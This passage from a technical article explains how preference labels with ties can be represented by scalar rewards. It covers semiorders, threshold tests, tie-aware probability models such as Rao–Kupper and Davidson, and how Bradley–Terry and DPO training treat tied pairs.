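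Dziewulski also proves a result about walks that don't close. If a walk from x to y in a semiorder has more strict steps than ties, then x ≻ y, and if the numbers are equal, x is above y in the hidden order. For example, a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d has two strict steps and one tie, so any utility that fits those three labels puts a more than a threshold above d, even though the judge never compared them. Someone collecting labels could use this to choose useful comparisons to ask for, because a judge who calls a and d tied has ruled out a threshold representation.

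The six labels would have a scalar representation if the judge could notice a utility gap of exactly 1 in some pairs and miss it in others, because utilities of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 make all six labelled gaps exactly 1. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) allows this inconsistency by using two thresholds. The judge never notices gaps below the lower threshold, always notices gaps above the upper one, and may or may not notice gaps in between.

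For fully compared labels without a strict cycle, they measure how far the labels are from a semiorder by the smallest ratio of the upper threshold to the lower one that fits the labels. Unless the labels form a weak order, this equals the largest ratio of strict steps to ties in any closed walk. The two-pairs and chain-and-outsider patterns both have a ratio of 1, so they too narrowly fail to be semiorders. For a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c, the ratio is 2, since the judge noticed two gaps but not their sum.

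### Running the test

A shortest-path algorithm can search for an offending closed walk without listing every closed walk. Each response is a node in a graph, and each permitted step is a directed edge. A tie gives an edge of length 1 in each direction. A strict label gives an edge of length −(1 + ε) from the better response to the worse one, where ε is a small positive number that stands in for "more than". An offending walk is then a closed walk whose total length is negative.

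The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths when some lengths are negative, works as follows for n responses:

1. Give every response the number 0.
2. Go through all the labels. If x ≻ y and y's number is less than 1 + ε below x's, lower y's number until it is exactly 1 + ε below. If x ~ y and one number is more than 1 above the other, lower it until it is exactly 1 above.
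3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass changes nothing, or until n passes have each changed something.

If a pass changes nothing, the numbers satisfy every condition, so they are a threshold representation. For example, with the vaccine labels a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c and ε = 0.1, the strict label lowers c to −1.1, and the tie between b and c then lowers b to −0.1. The second pass changes nothing, so utilities of 0 for a, −0.1 for b and −1.1 for c represent the labels.

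For the six-response ring, the first pass lowers b to −1.1, c to −0.1, d to −1.2, e to −0.2, f to −1.3 and finally a to −0.3. But b must be 1.1 below a, so the second pass lowers every number by another 0.3, and so does each later pass. The numbers are still falling after six passes, so the labels have no scalar representation.

Running n passes is enough because a route that never visits a response twice has at most n − 1 steps. If no round trip has negative length, some shortest route to each response is of this kind, so the numbers settle within n − 1 passes. *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths* (2017), by the same three mathematicians as *A Simple Proof*, proves the underlying theorem that suitable numbers exist if and only if no round trip has negative length.

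We still need to check that every negative round trip breaks the original rule. Let ε be positive and at most 1/n, and take a negative round trip with s strict steps and t ties that doesn't repeat a response. Then t < s(1 + ε). Since s is at most n, this gives t < s + 1, so there are at least as many strict steps as ties. There must also be a strict step, because ties alone have positive length. So if no closed walk breaks the rule, the algorithm finds a threshold representation, which proves the converse.

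The running time grows with the number of responses times the number of labels, which is small for a single prompt. If the labels have no scalar representation, tracing the last changes backwards recovers an offending walk, which shows a developer which labels conflict.

The same conditions can serve as a training loss. Write max(0, z) for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and add up these penalties:

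- For each x ≻ y, max(0, 1 + ε − (u(x) − u(y))).
- For each x ~ y, max(0, |u(x) − u(y)| − 1).

The penalty for a tie is zero when the two rewards differ by at most 1. In this dead zone, the loss pushes tied rewards neither together nor apart. The total loss can reach zero if and only if the labels pass the test. If it is zero, the rewards are a threshold representation, and if the labels pass, the numbers from the algorithm make it zero. The margin ε is necessary because without it, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 would bring the loss to zero on the six-response ring, which has no threshold representation.

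When a set of labels has no scalar representation, the lowest possible loss shows how far the set is from having one. The penalties along a closed walk that uses no label twice must add up to at least s(1 + ε) − t. With ε at 0.1, the minimum loss is 0.3 for the six-response ring, 1.2 for a ≻ b ≻ c ~ a and 3.3 for a strict cycle of three. If each response's reward is a free number, the loss is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest value. A neural network has to compute rewards from text, so it may not reach zero loss even on labels that have a scalar representation.

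### How many responses a prompt needs

When a prompt has two responses and one label for the pair, a scalar reward can always represent that label in all three senses. Equal rewards represent a tie, and a reward of 2 for the preferred response and 0 for the other represents a strict label. A dataset with only one labelled pair per prompt therefore can't violate any of the conditions, however many prompts it has.

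Three responses can violate the threshold condition only by forming a bad triad, which is either a strict cycle or a chain a ≻ b ≻ c whose ends tie. Detecting a bad triad requires labels on all three pairs. The two-pairs and chain-and-outsider patterns involve four responses, but the four labels in the closed walk are enough to establish a violation, however the judge labels the other two pairs.

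To test whether a threshold representation fits their judges' labels, developers need several responses per prompt and separate pairwise comparisons that form loops.

When each prompt has few responses, the main constraint is that the model must generalise. A table with a separate number for every response could fit any set of isolated pairs, but it could not score new responses. A reward model has to apply what it learned from one prompt to others, so labels from different prompts can conflict.

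Suppose a model bases its reward only on whether a response is long, medium or short. The judge prefers a long answer to a medium one on one prompt, prefers a medium answer to a short one on another, and rates a long and a short answer as tied on a third. Together these labels form the chain with tied ends, even though no prompt has more than two responses. The model's three rewards can't fit all three labels with one threshold.

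A model that also takes the topic as input could fit the labels, because length may matter for the first two questions but not for the third. The conflict comes from the simpler model's limitations and is not evidence that the judge is inconsistent.

The counting rule extends to any reward that is a weighted sum of measured features, such as length or number of citations. For each strict label i, let dᵢ be the list of feature differences, better minus worse. For each tie j, let eⱼ be the same list, taken in either direction. By a standard result on linear inequalities, no feature weights fit the labels with a threshold of 1 exactly when there are multipliers αᵢ and βⱼ with

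Σ αᵢdᵢ + Σ βⱼeⱼ = 0 and Σ αᵢ ≥ Σ |βⱼ|,

where no αᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. So the feature differences cancel out, and the strict labels carry at least as much total weight as the ties. A closed walk is the special case in which the differences cancel because the walk returns to its starting point. A model with more features can avoid more of these conflicts, but it also has more freedom in how it fits the labels it has seen.

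### Infinitely many responses

If there is no limit on length, a prompt has infinitely many possible responses. The set of responses is still countable, because text uses a finite set of characters and we can therefore arrange the responses in a list. The conditions for exact and order-only representations stay the same for countable sets. We can go down the list and give each response a score between the scores of those that must be below it and those that must be above it, or the same score as one it must equal, because there is always another number between two different numbers.

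A fixed threshold takes that room away. Suppose a prompt asks for a fraction, the larger the better, and the judge compares the answers by exact arithmetic:

1 ≻ 1/2 ≻ 1/3 ≻ 1/4 ≻ …, and every one of these beats 0.

The fractions themselves are an exact representation. But with a threshold of 1, the utility must fall by more than 1 at each step down the chain. Suppose the answer "1" had utility 100 and "0" had utility 0. Then "1/101", a hundred steps below "1", would have a utility below 0, although the judge prefers it to "0". A larger starting utility leads to the same contradiction after more steps. So labels on an infinite set can have an exact representation but no threshold representation, which never happens on a finite set.

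The chain is a problem because it is endless and stays above some item. An endless descending chain with no item below it causes no problem, because its utilities can fall without bound. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) calls a relation regular with respect to sequences if it has no endless descending chain above an item and no endless ascending chain below one. Every relation with a fixed-threshold utility must be regular.

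For a countable semiorder, regularity is also enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot credit the first proof to Kenneth Manders in 1981 and a more elementary one to Avraham Beja and Itzhak Gilboa in 1992. They add a third that builds the utilities step by step. They also show that regularity doesn't have to be assumed separately if a finite sequence of ties connects every two items. By the counting rule, if k ties connect x to y, a chain of strict labels from x down to y can have at most k − 1 steps, so it can't be endless.

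Developers cap the length of responses, so the set of possible responses is finite and a threshold representation of a semiorder always exists in practice. The rewards may still need to span a very wide range. For example, a chain of 1,000 responses, each noticeably better than the next, requires rewards that span more than 999 thresholds.

On an uncountable set, such as all possible movements of a robot arm, even a weak order may have no exact scalar representation. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) gives the standard example of a judge who compares two continuous qualities and considers the second only when two options tie on the first. A scalar reward would have to give each level of the first quality its own interval of rewards, separate from all the others. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there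 are uncountably many levels and only countably many rational numbers.

In *Semiorders and thresholds of utility discrimination*, Induráin and Candeal (2011) determined when a semiorder on an arbitrary infinite set has a fixed-threshold utility. As Estevan (2020) states the result in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, the semiorder must be regular and meet a separability condition, which means roughly that countably many items are enough to mark out the positions of all the others.

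## Noisy judges: probability models with a threshold

So far we have assumed that a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, but real judges are not this consistent. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that the just-noticeable difference depends on this inconsistency. When verdicts vary, the data for a pair is the frequency of each verdict. Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, describes a body of theory that uses such frequencies to study when a judge who is not fully consistent is at least "probabilistically consistent".

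### From probabilities to semiorders

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that x beats y with probability σ(d), and say that x clearly beats y when it wins at least 75% of the time. That means odds of at least 3 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model the logarithm of the odds is the reward gap, so the condition is

d ≥ ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

This is one utility with one threshold, so "clearly beats" is a semiorder. Any other cut-off p above 50% also gives a semiorder, with threshold ln(p/(1 − p)).

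One set of rewards therefore generates a family of semiorders. The table applies several cut-offs to the five items from earlier, whose rewards are 3.0, 2.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.

| Cut-off | Threshold on the reward gap | Strict pairs (of 10) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 7 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 9 |

The family is nested, since a pair that is strict at one cut-off is strict at every lower one. It also contains much more information than any of its members. The ten labels at the 75% cut-off constrain the gaps between neighbours only very loosely, but the labels at all possible cut-offs together determine every probability p, and d = ln(p/(1 − p)) then gives each gap exactly.

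The semiorders in a homogeneous family must agree on how to rank the items. Fred Roberts studied this property in a RAND memorandum (1969) and a journal article (1971), both titled *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*. He compared various conditions for probabilistic consistency, which all mean roughly that the relations form a homogeneous family of semiorders, and found that almost all of them are equivalent.

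A well-known condition of this sort is strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. With frequencies of 60% and 75%, x must beat z at least 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry is stricter because it multiplies the odds, 1.5 and 3, which fixes the frequency at about 82%.

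Strong stochastic transitivity is enough for every cut-off above 50% to produce a semiorder. Under this condition, we can rank items by placing x at or above y when x wins at least half of their comparisons. An item x ranked at or above y then does at least as well as y against every third item z. When z ranks below both, this is the condition itself, and the other positions of z are as easy to check. So at any cut-off, a higher item beats everything that a lower one beats, and whatever beats the higher item also beats the lower one. This excludes both forbidden patterns, by the same arguments as for a threshold that varies with utility.

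In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan (2018) traces the use of probability cut-offs to Luce's 1959 monograph on choice. He adds that Roberts proved that a family of semiorders can come from Luce's choice model only if it satisfies a generalised form of strong stochastic transitivity. For pairs, Luce's model is the Bradley–Terry model.

All this applies to frequencies, and estimating them takes many verdicts per pair. Each verdict is a random draw, so if each pair is labeled only once, the labels can violate the semiorder conditions even when the underlying probabilities satisfy them.

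### Graded labels

Many forms ask how much better the preferred response is. Suppose a consistent judge says "slightly better" when the gap is more than 1 and "much better" when it is more than some larger number k. Then "at least slightly better" and "much better" are both semiorders, and the second is nested inside the first.

Even if each relation is a semiorder, a single reward may not fit them all. Suppose the judge calls a slightly better than b, b much better than c, and a only slightly better than c. "At least slightly better" ranks the responses a, b, c, and "much better" holds only between b and c, so both relations are semiorders. But no reward fits both, because a must be above b and b must be more than k above c. That puts a more than k above c, which contradicts the judge's label of only slightly better. Methods for sorting options on several criteria also require the relations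 to be compatible. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2021), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, note that the separate thresholds for weak preference, preference and veto can vary with the score as long as the relations form a "homogeneous chain of semiorders".

Graded labels constrain rewards more than plain ones, because "slightly better" also sets an upper limit on the gap. The ratio between the two thresholds matters too. Two examples show how labels can restrict it:

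- If a is slightly better than b, b slightly better than c, and a slightly better than c, the gap between a and c is more than 2 but at most k. So k must be greater than 2.
- If a ~ b and b ~ c but a is much better than c, the gap between a and c is at most 2 but more than k. So k must be less than 2.

A judge who gives the first set of labels on one trio and the second on another cannot be represented with two fixed thresholds. For any given k, the shortest-path test still works if ε is small enough. "Much better" gives an edge of length −(k + ε) from the better response to the worse one. "Slightly better" gives an edge of length −(1 + ε) in that direction and an edge of length k in the opposite direction.

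A noisy judge perceives the quality gap plus a random error and reports the grade that the total falls into. Models of this kind are called cumulative link models, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews them. They can also allow for judges who use the scale differently, by letting the thresholds vary between judges while keeping the items' underlying qualities the same.

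### The Rao–Kupper model

With only three grades (x is better, y is better, tie) and logistic noise, the cumulative model is one that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. They reasoned that a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. Let the judge perceive d plus an error, where the error is below t with probability σ(t). The judge prefers x if the total is above a threshold α, prefers y if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie. This gives

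P(x ≻ y) = σ(d − α)
P(y ≻ x) = σ(−d − α)
P(x ~ y) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, who use the model to train language models, also give it in terms of strengths. With λ = e^r for each response and ν = e^α,

P(x ≻ y) = λ(x) / (λ(x) + ν · λ(y)).

The model multiplies y's strength by ν when computing the probability that x wins, and x's strength by ν when computing the probability that y wins. At α = 0, ν is 1, so ties disappear and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so a judge who ties 20% of such pairs has ν = 1.5 and α ≈ 0.41.

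The model has a simple link to semiorders. Since σ(d − α) is more than a half exactly when d > α, the relation "x wins more than half of all comparisons, counting ties as comparisons" is a semiorder whose threshold is α itself. Normal noise has the same property, and Cattelan fits that version to a survey of 303 students in Vienna. The students compared six European universities in pairs and could say that they had no preference. The estimated worths were:

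| University | Estimated worth |
|---|---|
| London | 0.998 |
| Paris | 0.566 |
| Barcelona | 0.332 |
| St. Gallen | 0.324 |
| Milan | 0.241 |
| Stockholm | 0 |

The estimated threshold was 0.153. In each of the 15 pairs, more than half of the students who answered chose the same university if and only if the two universities' worths differed by more than this threshold. The three middle universities tie with each other and every other pair is strict, so this semiorder is also a weak order.

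The model is less accurate about how often students had no preference. It predicts about 12% for each pair among the middle three universities, but the actual shares were 22% for Milan and Barcelona and 8% for St. Gallen and Barcelona. A single threshold for all pairs evidently doesn't fully capture which universities students find hard to compare. The "noise" here also includes disagreement between students, which differs from one person's limited perception.

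### The Davidson model

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no perceptual threshold. It starts from Luce's choice axiom, which in this setting requires the odds of x winning against y winning to equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(x ≻ y) / P(y ≻ x) = λ(x)/λ(y) = e^d.

The Rao–Kupper model violates this axiom. With ν = 3 and a gap of 1, the model gives odds of 4.4 to 1, but the axiom requires 2.7 to 1.

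The axiom leaves the probability of a tie open. Davidson proposed making it proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so that P(x ~ y) = 2ν · √(P(x ≻ y) · P(y ≻ x)), where this ν is a separate parameter from Rao and Kupper's. If q is the probability that y wins, then x wins with probability q · e^d and they tie with probability 2ν · q · e^(d/2). The three must add up to 1, which determines q and gives

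P(x ≻ y) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
P(x ~ y) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν).

Equal responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν). At ν = 1, the probability that x wins simplifies to σ(d/2)². A judge would produce the same probability by looking at the pair twice, independently preferring x with probability σ(d/2) each time, and declaring a tie whenever the two looks disagreed. Under this interpretation, ties come from the judge's inconsistency, and even the smallest difference between responses influences the judge.

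Chen and colleagues assume that equal responses tie half the time, which means ν = 3 in Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 in Davidson. With those values, the models compare as follows.

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: x wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: x wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

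In both models, ties are most likely when the rewards are equal and become rarer as the gap d grows. For large gaps, the tie probability falls in proportion to e^(−d/2) in Davidson's model and e^(−d) in Rao–Kupper, so a tie between two responses with very different rewards is much less likely under Rao–Kupper. Comparisons that don't end in a tie follow Bradley–Terry exactly in Davidson's model but not in Rao–Kupper, which matters for developers who drop ties before training.

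Rao–Kupper is the more natural model for labels from judges with a just-noticeable difference, because its parameter α is such a difference with noise added. Davidson's model is easier to defend if ties reflect hesitation between responses that differ in kind.

### When a model can fit every label

The threshold in Rao–Kupper and the threshold in a semiorder are more closely related than the derivation suggests. Take a finite set of labels with one verdict for each labelled pair. If the rewards and α are both free, then:

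Rao–Kupper can make every label as probable as one likes if and only if the labels have a threshold representation.

Suppose first that the labels have a threshold representation, with utility u and threshold δ. If a tied gap equals δ, we can raise δ slightly and still keep it below every strict gap, because there are finitely many strict labels. Every labelled gap is then on the correct side of the threshold and at least some positive distance m from it. Scaling both u and δ by a large number s gives r = s · u and α = s · δ. Each strict label then has probability at least σ(sm), and each tie has probability at least 1 − 2σ(−sm). Both bounds approach 1 as s grows. When sm is 10, every label has a probability above 99.99%.

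For the other direction, it is enough that every label has a probability above 50%. If P(x ≻ y) is above 50%, then d > α. If a tie has a probability above 50%, neither response wins more than half the time, and in fact each wins less than half, so d lies strictly between −α and α. The rewards are therefore a threshold representation with threshold α. (If there are no ties and α is 0, any positive threshold smaller than the smallest strict gap will do.)

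The second half of the proof also shows that if the labels have no threshold representation, then for any rewards and α, at least one label has a probability of 50% or less. The total loss, the sum of −log P over the labels, is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.69.

Davidson's model has the same property, although it has no explicit threshold. A strict label with a probability above 50% requires d > 2 ln(2ν), and a tie with a probability above 50% requires |d| < 2 ln(2ν). The same stretching proves the converse if ν grows along with the rewards. So when noise is small compared with the reward gaps, both models turn into semiorders, and the choice between them matters only for noisy labels.

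Fixing ν prevents a perfect fit. In Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, the probability of a tie is at most 50%, which it reaches when the two responses have equal rewards. The vaccine labels a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c have a threshold representation, but with ν = 3 the best-fitting rewards, about 1.8, 0.9 and 0, give each tie a probability of only 43% and the strict label 67%. With α free, rewards of 40, 20 and 0 and an α of 30 give all three labels probabilities above 99.99%.

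A free ν still isn't always better. Rewards of 40, 20 and 0 describe a judge who almost never wavers, and three verdicts are very weak evidence for that. Repeated verdicts that conflict rule out a perfect fit and give a finite estimate of the noise. A value of ν fitted across many prompts would also be more credible than one assumed in advance.

### Horan's threshold Luce rules

Luce's two theories of imperfect discrimination have opposite weaknesses. His 1956 theory, the semiorder, doesn't predict what people choose when they can't tell two options apart. His 1959 theory makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its strength, so even a clearly inferior option has some chance of being chosen. Horan combines the two in a model of forced choice, in which the judge must pick one response.

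Each option x has an interval of utilities B(x) and a single utility v(x). The judge first eliminates any option whose interval lies wholly below another option's, then picks one of the rest with probability proportional to v(x). Horan requires v(x) to lie within B(x). Horan also requires that if v(x) > v(y), then B(x) is higher than B(y) at one or both ends and lower at neither. No interval then lies strictly inside another, so the eliminations form a semiorder.

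Suppose a has strength 2.25, b has 1.5 and c has 1, and their intervals let a eliminate c but allow no other eliminations. Then a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and a beats c every time. Under Bradley–Terry, a would beat c only 69% of the time. If the judge sees all three at once, c is eliminated and the judge picks a 60% of the time and b 40%, even though c would win 40% of its comparisons with b alone.

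Horan proves that choice probabilities come from such a model if and only if they satisfy two conditions that Luce stated in 1959:

- **The original choice axiom.** If the judge sometimes picks each option in every pair, the probability of picking an option from a menu equals the probability of picking from a smaller menu that contains it, times the probability of the option within that smaller menu. If one option never wins against some other option on the menu, removing it changes nothing.
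- **Luce's transitivity.** If x beats y at least half the time, y beats z at least half the time, and one of the two always wins, then x always beats z.

Horan's model depends on the part of Luce's choice axiom that deals with options that never win. Most later work dropped that part, and critics in Luce's day called his treatment of zero probabilities artificial.

The model also gives the distance between two tied responses, which plain ties leave undetermined. In the example, a and b are both sometimes chosen, and the 60% gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Multiplying odds along a chain of such pairs extends the scale to responses that the judge never confuses. If no chain connects two groups of responses, the choices don't determine the distance between them. In practice, it is hard to establish that a response never wins, because one that wins 1% of the time still has a 37%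 chance of losing 100 comparisons in a row.

### Does counting noticeable differences measure quality?

If each just-noticeable difference is a unit, the number of units between two items might measure how far apart they really are. Psychologists have argued about this since Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation with his 1860 book, concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

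In the usual account, Fechner assumed Weber's law, that the just-noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the stimulus, and also that all just-noticeable differences feel equally large. He supposedly treated these finite steps as infinitely small and solved the resulting differential equation. The physicist Elsas objected in 1886 that the solution contradicts the second assumption. If people notice increases of 10%, the formula makes one noticeable step worth 0.95 units instead of 1, and if they notice only increases of 50%, the step is worth 0.81. Luce and Ward Edwards attacked the same step in the argument in 1958, and by the 1960s most specialists thought Fechner's mathematics was flawed.

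Luce and Edwards, and later Luce and Eugene Galanter in their 1963 chapter "Discrimination", proposed instead to use how often people judge one stimulus greater than another to find a scale on which that probability depends only on the difference between the two stimuli's values. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the reward is such a scale for responses.

In *The Fechnerian Idea*, Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) defend Fechner by showing that he derived his law twice, both times validly, without using just-noticeable differences. He assumed that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. Felt differences also add up, so if F gives the felt difference for each ratio, F(c/b) + F(b/a) = F(c/a), and the only reasonable functions that satisfy this are logarithms. On their reading, Fechner treated counting just-noticeable differences as a way to approximate the felt difference.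 If Weber's law also holds, the count is the felt difference, measured in noticeable steps and rounded down. Moving the cut-off closer to 50% makes the steps, and therefore the rounding error, as small as one likes.

The same reasoning applies to rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75% cut-off gives a step of 1.10. A reward gap of 3 contains two whole steps, so counting steps shows only that the gap is between 2.2 and 3.3. A 51% cut-off gives a step of 0.04, which narrows the range to between 2.96 and 3.00. But this would require 74 suitably spaced responses and, for each step, roughly 10,000 verdicts to tell 51% from 50%.

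Dzhafarov and Colonius therefore see the core of Fechner's method as adding up sensitivity, which is how steeply the probability of noticing a difference rises at each point of the scale. Applied to Bradley–Terry probabilities, this gives the reward gap times a constant. So counting yields a definite scale in the limit, but its unit depends on how inconsistent the judge is. Treating equally detectable improvements as equally valuable is a further assumption. If a judge's errors grow in proportion to quality, for instance, equal reward gaps correspond to equal ratios of quality, so an improvement from 1 to 2 has the same reward gap as one from 10 to 20.

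## What Bradley–Terry training does to tied pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss has no outcome for ties, so the rewards it produces for tied responses depend on how developers convert ties into a form it can use. The vaccine labels a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c are the smallest set where this choice matters. Suppose each response has its own free reward and training runs until the loss stops falling.

### Counting a tie as half a win

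If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, it adds −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) to the loss. The loss is convex and treats the a–b gap and the b–c gap alike, so both have the same value g at the minimum, and the a–c gap is 2g. The total loss is

−log σ(g) − log σ(−g) − log σ(2g).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2σ(g) − 1 = 2σ(−2g). With z = e^g, this becomes z³ − z² − z − 3 = 0, whose only real solution is z ≈ 2.13, so g ≈ 0.756. The rewards are 1.513, 0.756 and 0.

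The probabilities implied by these rewards match none of the three labels. The model predicts that a beats b and b beats c 68% of the time each, and that a beats c only 82% of the time. But the reward gap is 0.756 for each tied pair and 1.513 for the strict pair, so any threshold between the two reproduces every label. Training has therefore produced a threshold representation, although the loss contains no threshold.

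The same numbers can also be read using a model that allows ties. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that the chess rating system Elo, which scores a draw as half a win, implicitly assumes that x wins with probability σ(d)² and draws with probability 2σ(d)σ(−d). This is Davidson's model with its parameter at 1 and all gaps halved. Read this way, the same fit gives much more sensible probabilities, with a beating b 46% of the time, tying 43% of the time and losing 10% of the time.

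Half-counting also recovers the hidden order for larger sets, provided the judge has compared every pair equally often. At the minimum, each response's expected number of wins equals its observed score, as Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. In the example, a's score is 1.5, and its expected number of wins is 0.68 + 0.82 = 1.5. For response i, the expected number is the sum of σ(r(i) − r(j)) over the other responses j. Adding σ(0) = ½ for i itself makes the sum cover every response, so it is the same increasing function of r(i) for every i. A higher score therefore always means a higher reward. Because ties are worth half, sorting by score is the same as sorting by wins minus losses, which gives the hidden order of a semiorder.

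With half-counting, there may be no reward threshold that separates ties from strict preferences. Consider an example with six responses, a, b, c₁, c₂, c₃ and d. Response a ties with b and beats the rest. Response b ties with the three c's and beats d. The c's tie with each other and with d. Utilities of 1.2 for a, 0.9 for b, 0 for each c and −0.5 for d reproduce these labels with a threshold of 1. Half-counting instead gives rewards of 2.34 for a, 0.78 for b, 0 for each c and −0.40 for d. No threshold fits these rewards, because the tied pair a and b is 1.55 apart, while the strict pair b and d is only 1.18 apart.

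The three c's cause the problem because the Bradley–Terry loss counts each of a's wins over them as new evidence that a is better than b. Under a threshold rule, a's win over c₂ adds no information beyond its win over c₁.

### Dropping the ties

If developers drop the ties, only a ≻ c remains. The loss −log σ(r(a) − r(c)) falls whenever the gap grows, so it has no minimum. If each response's reward is a separate parameter, gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 reaches a gap of about 7.6 after 1,000 steps and 14.5 after a million. The label fixes only the sign of the gap, so its size depends on how long training ran.

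Response b has no data, and Butler and Whelan call the win probabilities of such an item "arbitrary". A neural network will still give b a reward, based on what it learned from other responses.

Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Lester Ford's 1957 result that finite rewards exist, and are unique up to a constant, if and only if the arrows lead from every response to every other. A half-counted tie supplies an arrow in each direction, which is why half-counting gave finite rewards above. If the ties are dropped and each pair has one verdict, the arrows in a consistent dataset never lead back to their starting point, so every labelled gap grows without limit.

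In direct preference optimization (DPO), the same thing happens to the language model itself. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) considers a dataset of separate pairs, each labelled once, and a model that can set every response's probability freely. For any β, the loss approaches its lowest value when the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero while the preferred ones keep some probability, however small. A larger β can slow this down but doesn't change the end result. In the vaccine example, DPO could move almost all the probability to b, or to a response nobody labelled, and still fit a ≻ c perfectly.

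Real training stops early and uses networks with shared parameters, which keeps the reward gaps finite but doesn't make them small for ties. Chen and colleagues found that DPO models trained without tied pairs gave new tied pairs win probabilities close to 0 or 1.

### Pulling tied rewards together

A half-counted tie contributes σ(d) − ½ to the slope of the loss, where d is the reward gap, so it pulls the two rewards together whenever they differ. Chen and colleagues show that the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses do the same when their parameters are fixed. At a reward gap of 1, the pull is 0.23 for half-counting, 0.37 for Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, and 0.12 for Davidson with ν = 1.

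This pull conflicts with the strict label a ≻ c. The a–c gap is the sum of the two tied gaps, so shrinking them also shrinks the a–c gap, which training on the strict label widens. The minimum balances these two effects at a point that depends on how many labels there are of each kind.

Suppose a model's reward is w times the number of clarifications in a response. Judges call a tie when two responses differ by one clarification, and always prefer the response with more when they differ by two. With two ties for each strict label, half-counting gives w = 0.756, as before. With 20 ties for each strict label, w falls to 0.167, and the model gives the response with two more clarifications only a 58% chance of winning. The additional ties are accurate, but they make the model worse at predicting strict labels.

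The dead-zone loss from the section on scalar representations avoids this conflict because it does not penalize tied gaps of up to 1. With its margin of ε for strict labels, any w from (1 + ε)/2 to 1 gives zero loss, whatever the mix of labels. The Rao–Kupper loss can behave similarly if α can grow. With α = 30 and a tied gap of 20, its gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of only about 0.00005.

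*Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that reward gaps for tied pairs cluster near zero under its tie-aware loss, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often gives these pairs sizeable gaps. The paper presents this as an advantage of its loss, and gaps near zero are the right goal if a tie means equality. In *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning simulators of puzzle games from preferences, an automatic judge declares a tie only when two predictions have exactly the same error, so ties are transitive and can't conflict with the strict labels. Counting these ties as half a win or excluding them made little consistent difference in that paper. When a tie means only that the judge couldn't see a difference, a loss that pulls the two rewards together constrains them more than the label justifies.

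### The bias when judges are noisy

With noisy judges and many verdicts per pair, we can ask how far each treatment moves the reward gap from its true value. Suppose the verdicts follow the Rao–Kupper model with gap d and parameter ν. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, by Liu, Ge and Zhu, works out the bias for forced choices. Random picks on ties, which it assumes, are on average the same as half-counting. The share of wins that x receives is

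q = P(x ≻ y) + ½ P(x ~ y),

and Bradley–Terry training fits the gap log(q/(1 − q)). Substituting the Rao–Kupper probabilities gives their Theorem 4.3:

fitted gap = d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d)) ].

For positive d, the logarithm is negative, so the fitted gap is too small. The error is less than log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 for ν = 3. The proportional error is largest for small gaps. With ν = 3, half-counting shrinks very small gaps by a quarter and a gap of 4 by only an eighth.

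Dropping the ties errs in the other direction. Training then fits the log-odds of the remaining verdicts:

fitted gap = log[ P(x ≻ y)/P(y ≻ x) ] = d + log[ (1 + νe^d) / (ν + e^d) ].

This is too large, because wins for the weaker response become rare faster than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The error is less than log ν, which is about 1.10 for ν = 3.

If ties follow Davidson's model instead, dropping them recovers the true gap d, because the odds between the two wins are still e^d. Half-counting them gives odds of (e^(d/2) + ν)/(e^(−d/2) + ν). At ν = 1 this equals e^(d/2), so the fitted gap is half the true one, and the error grows without limit as d increases.

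| True gap | Rao–Kupper (ν = 3), half-counted | Rao–Kupper, dropped | Davidson (ν = 1), half-counted | Davidson, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
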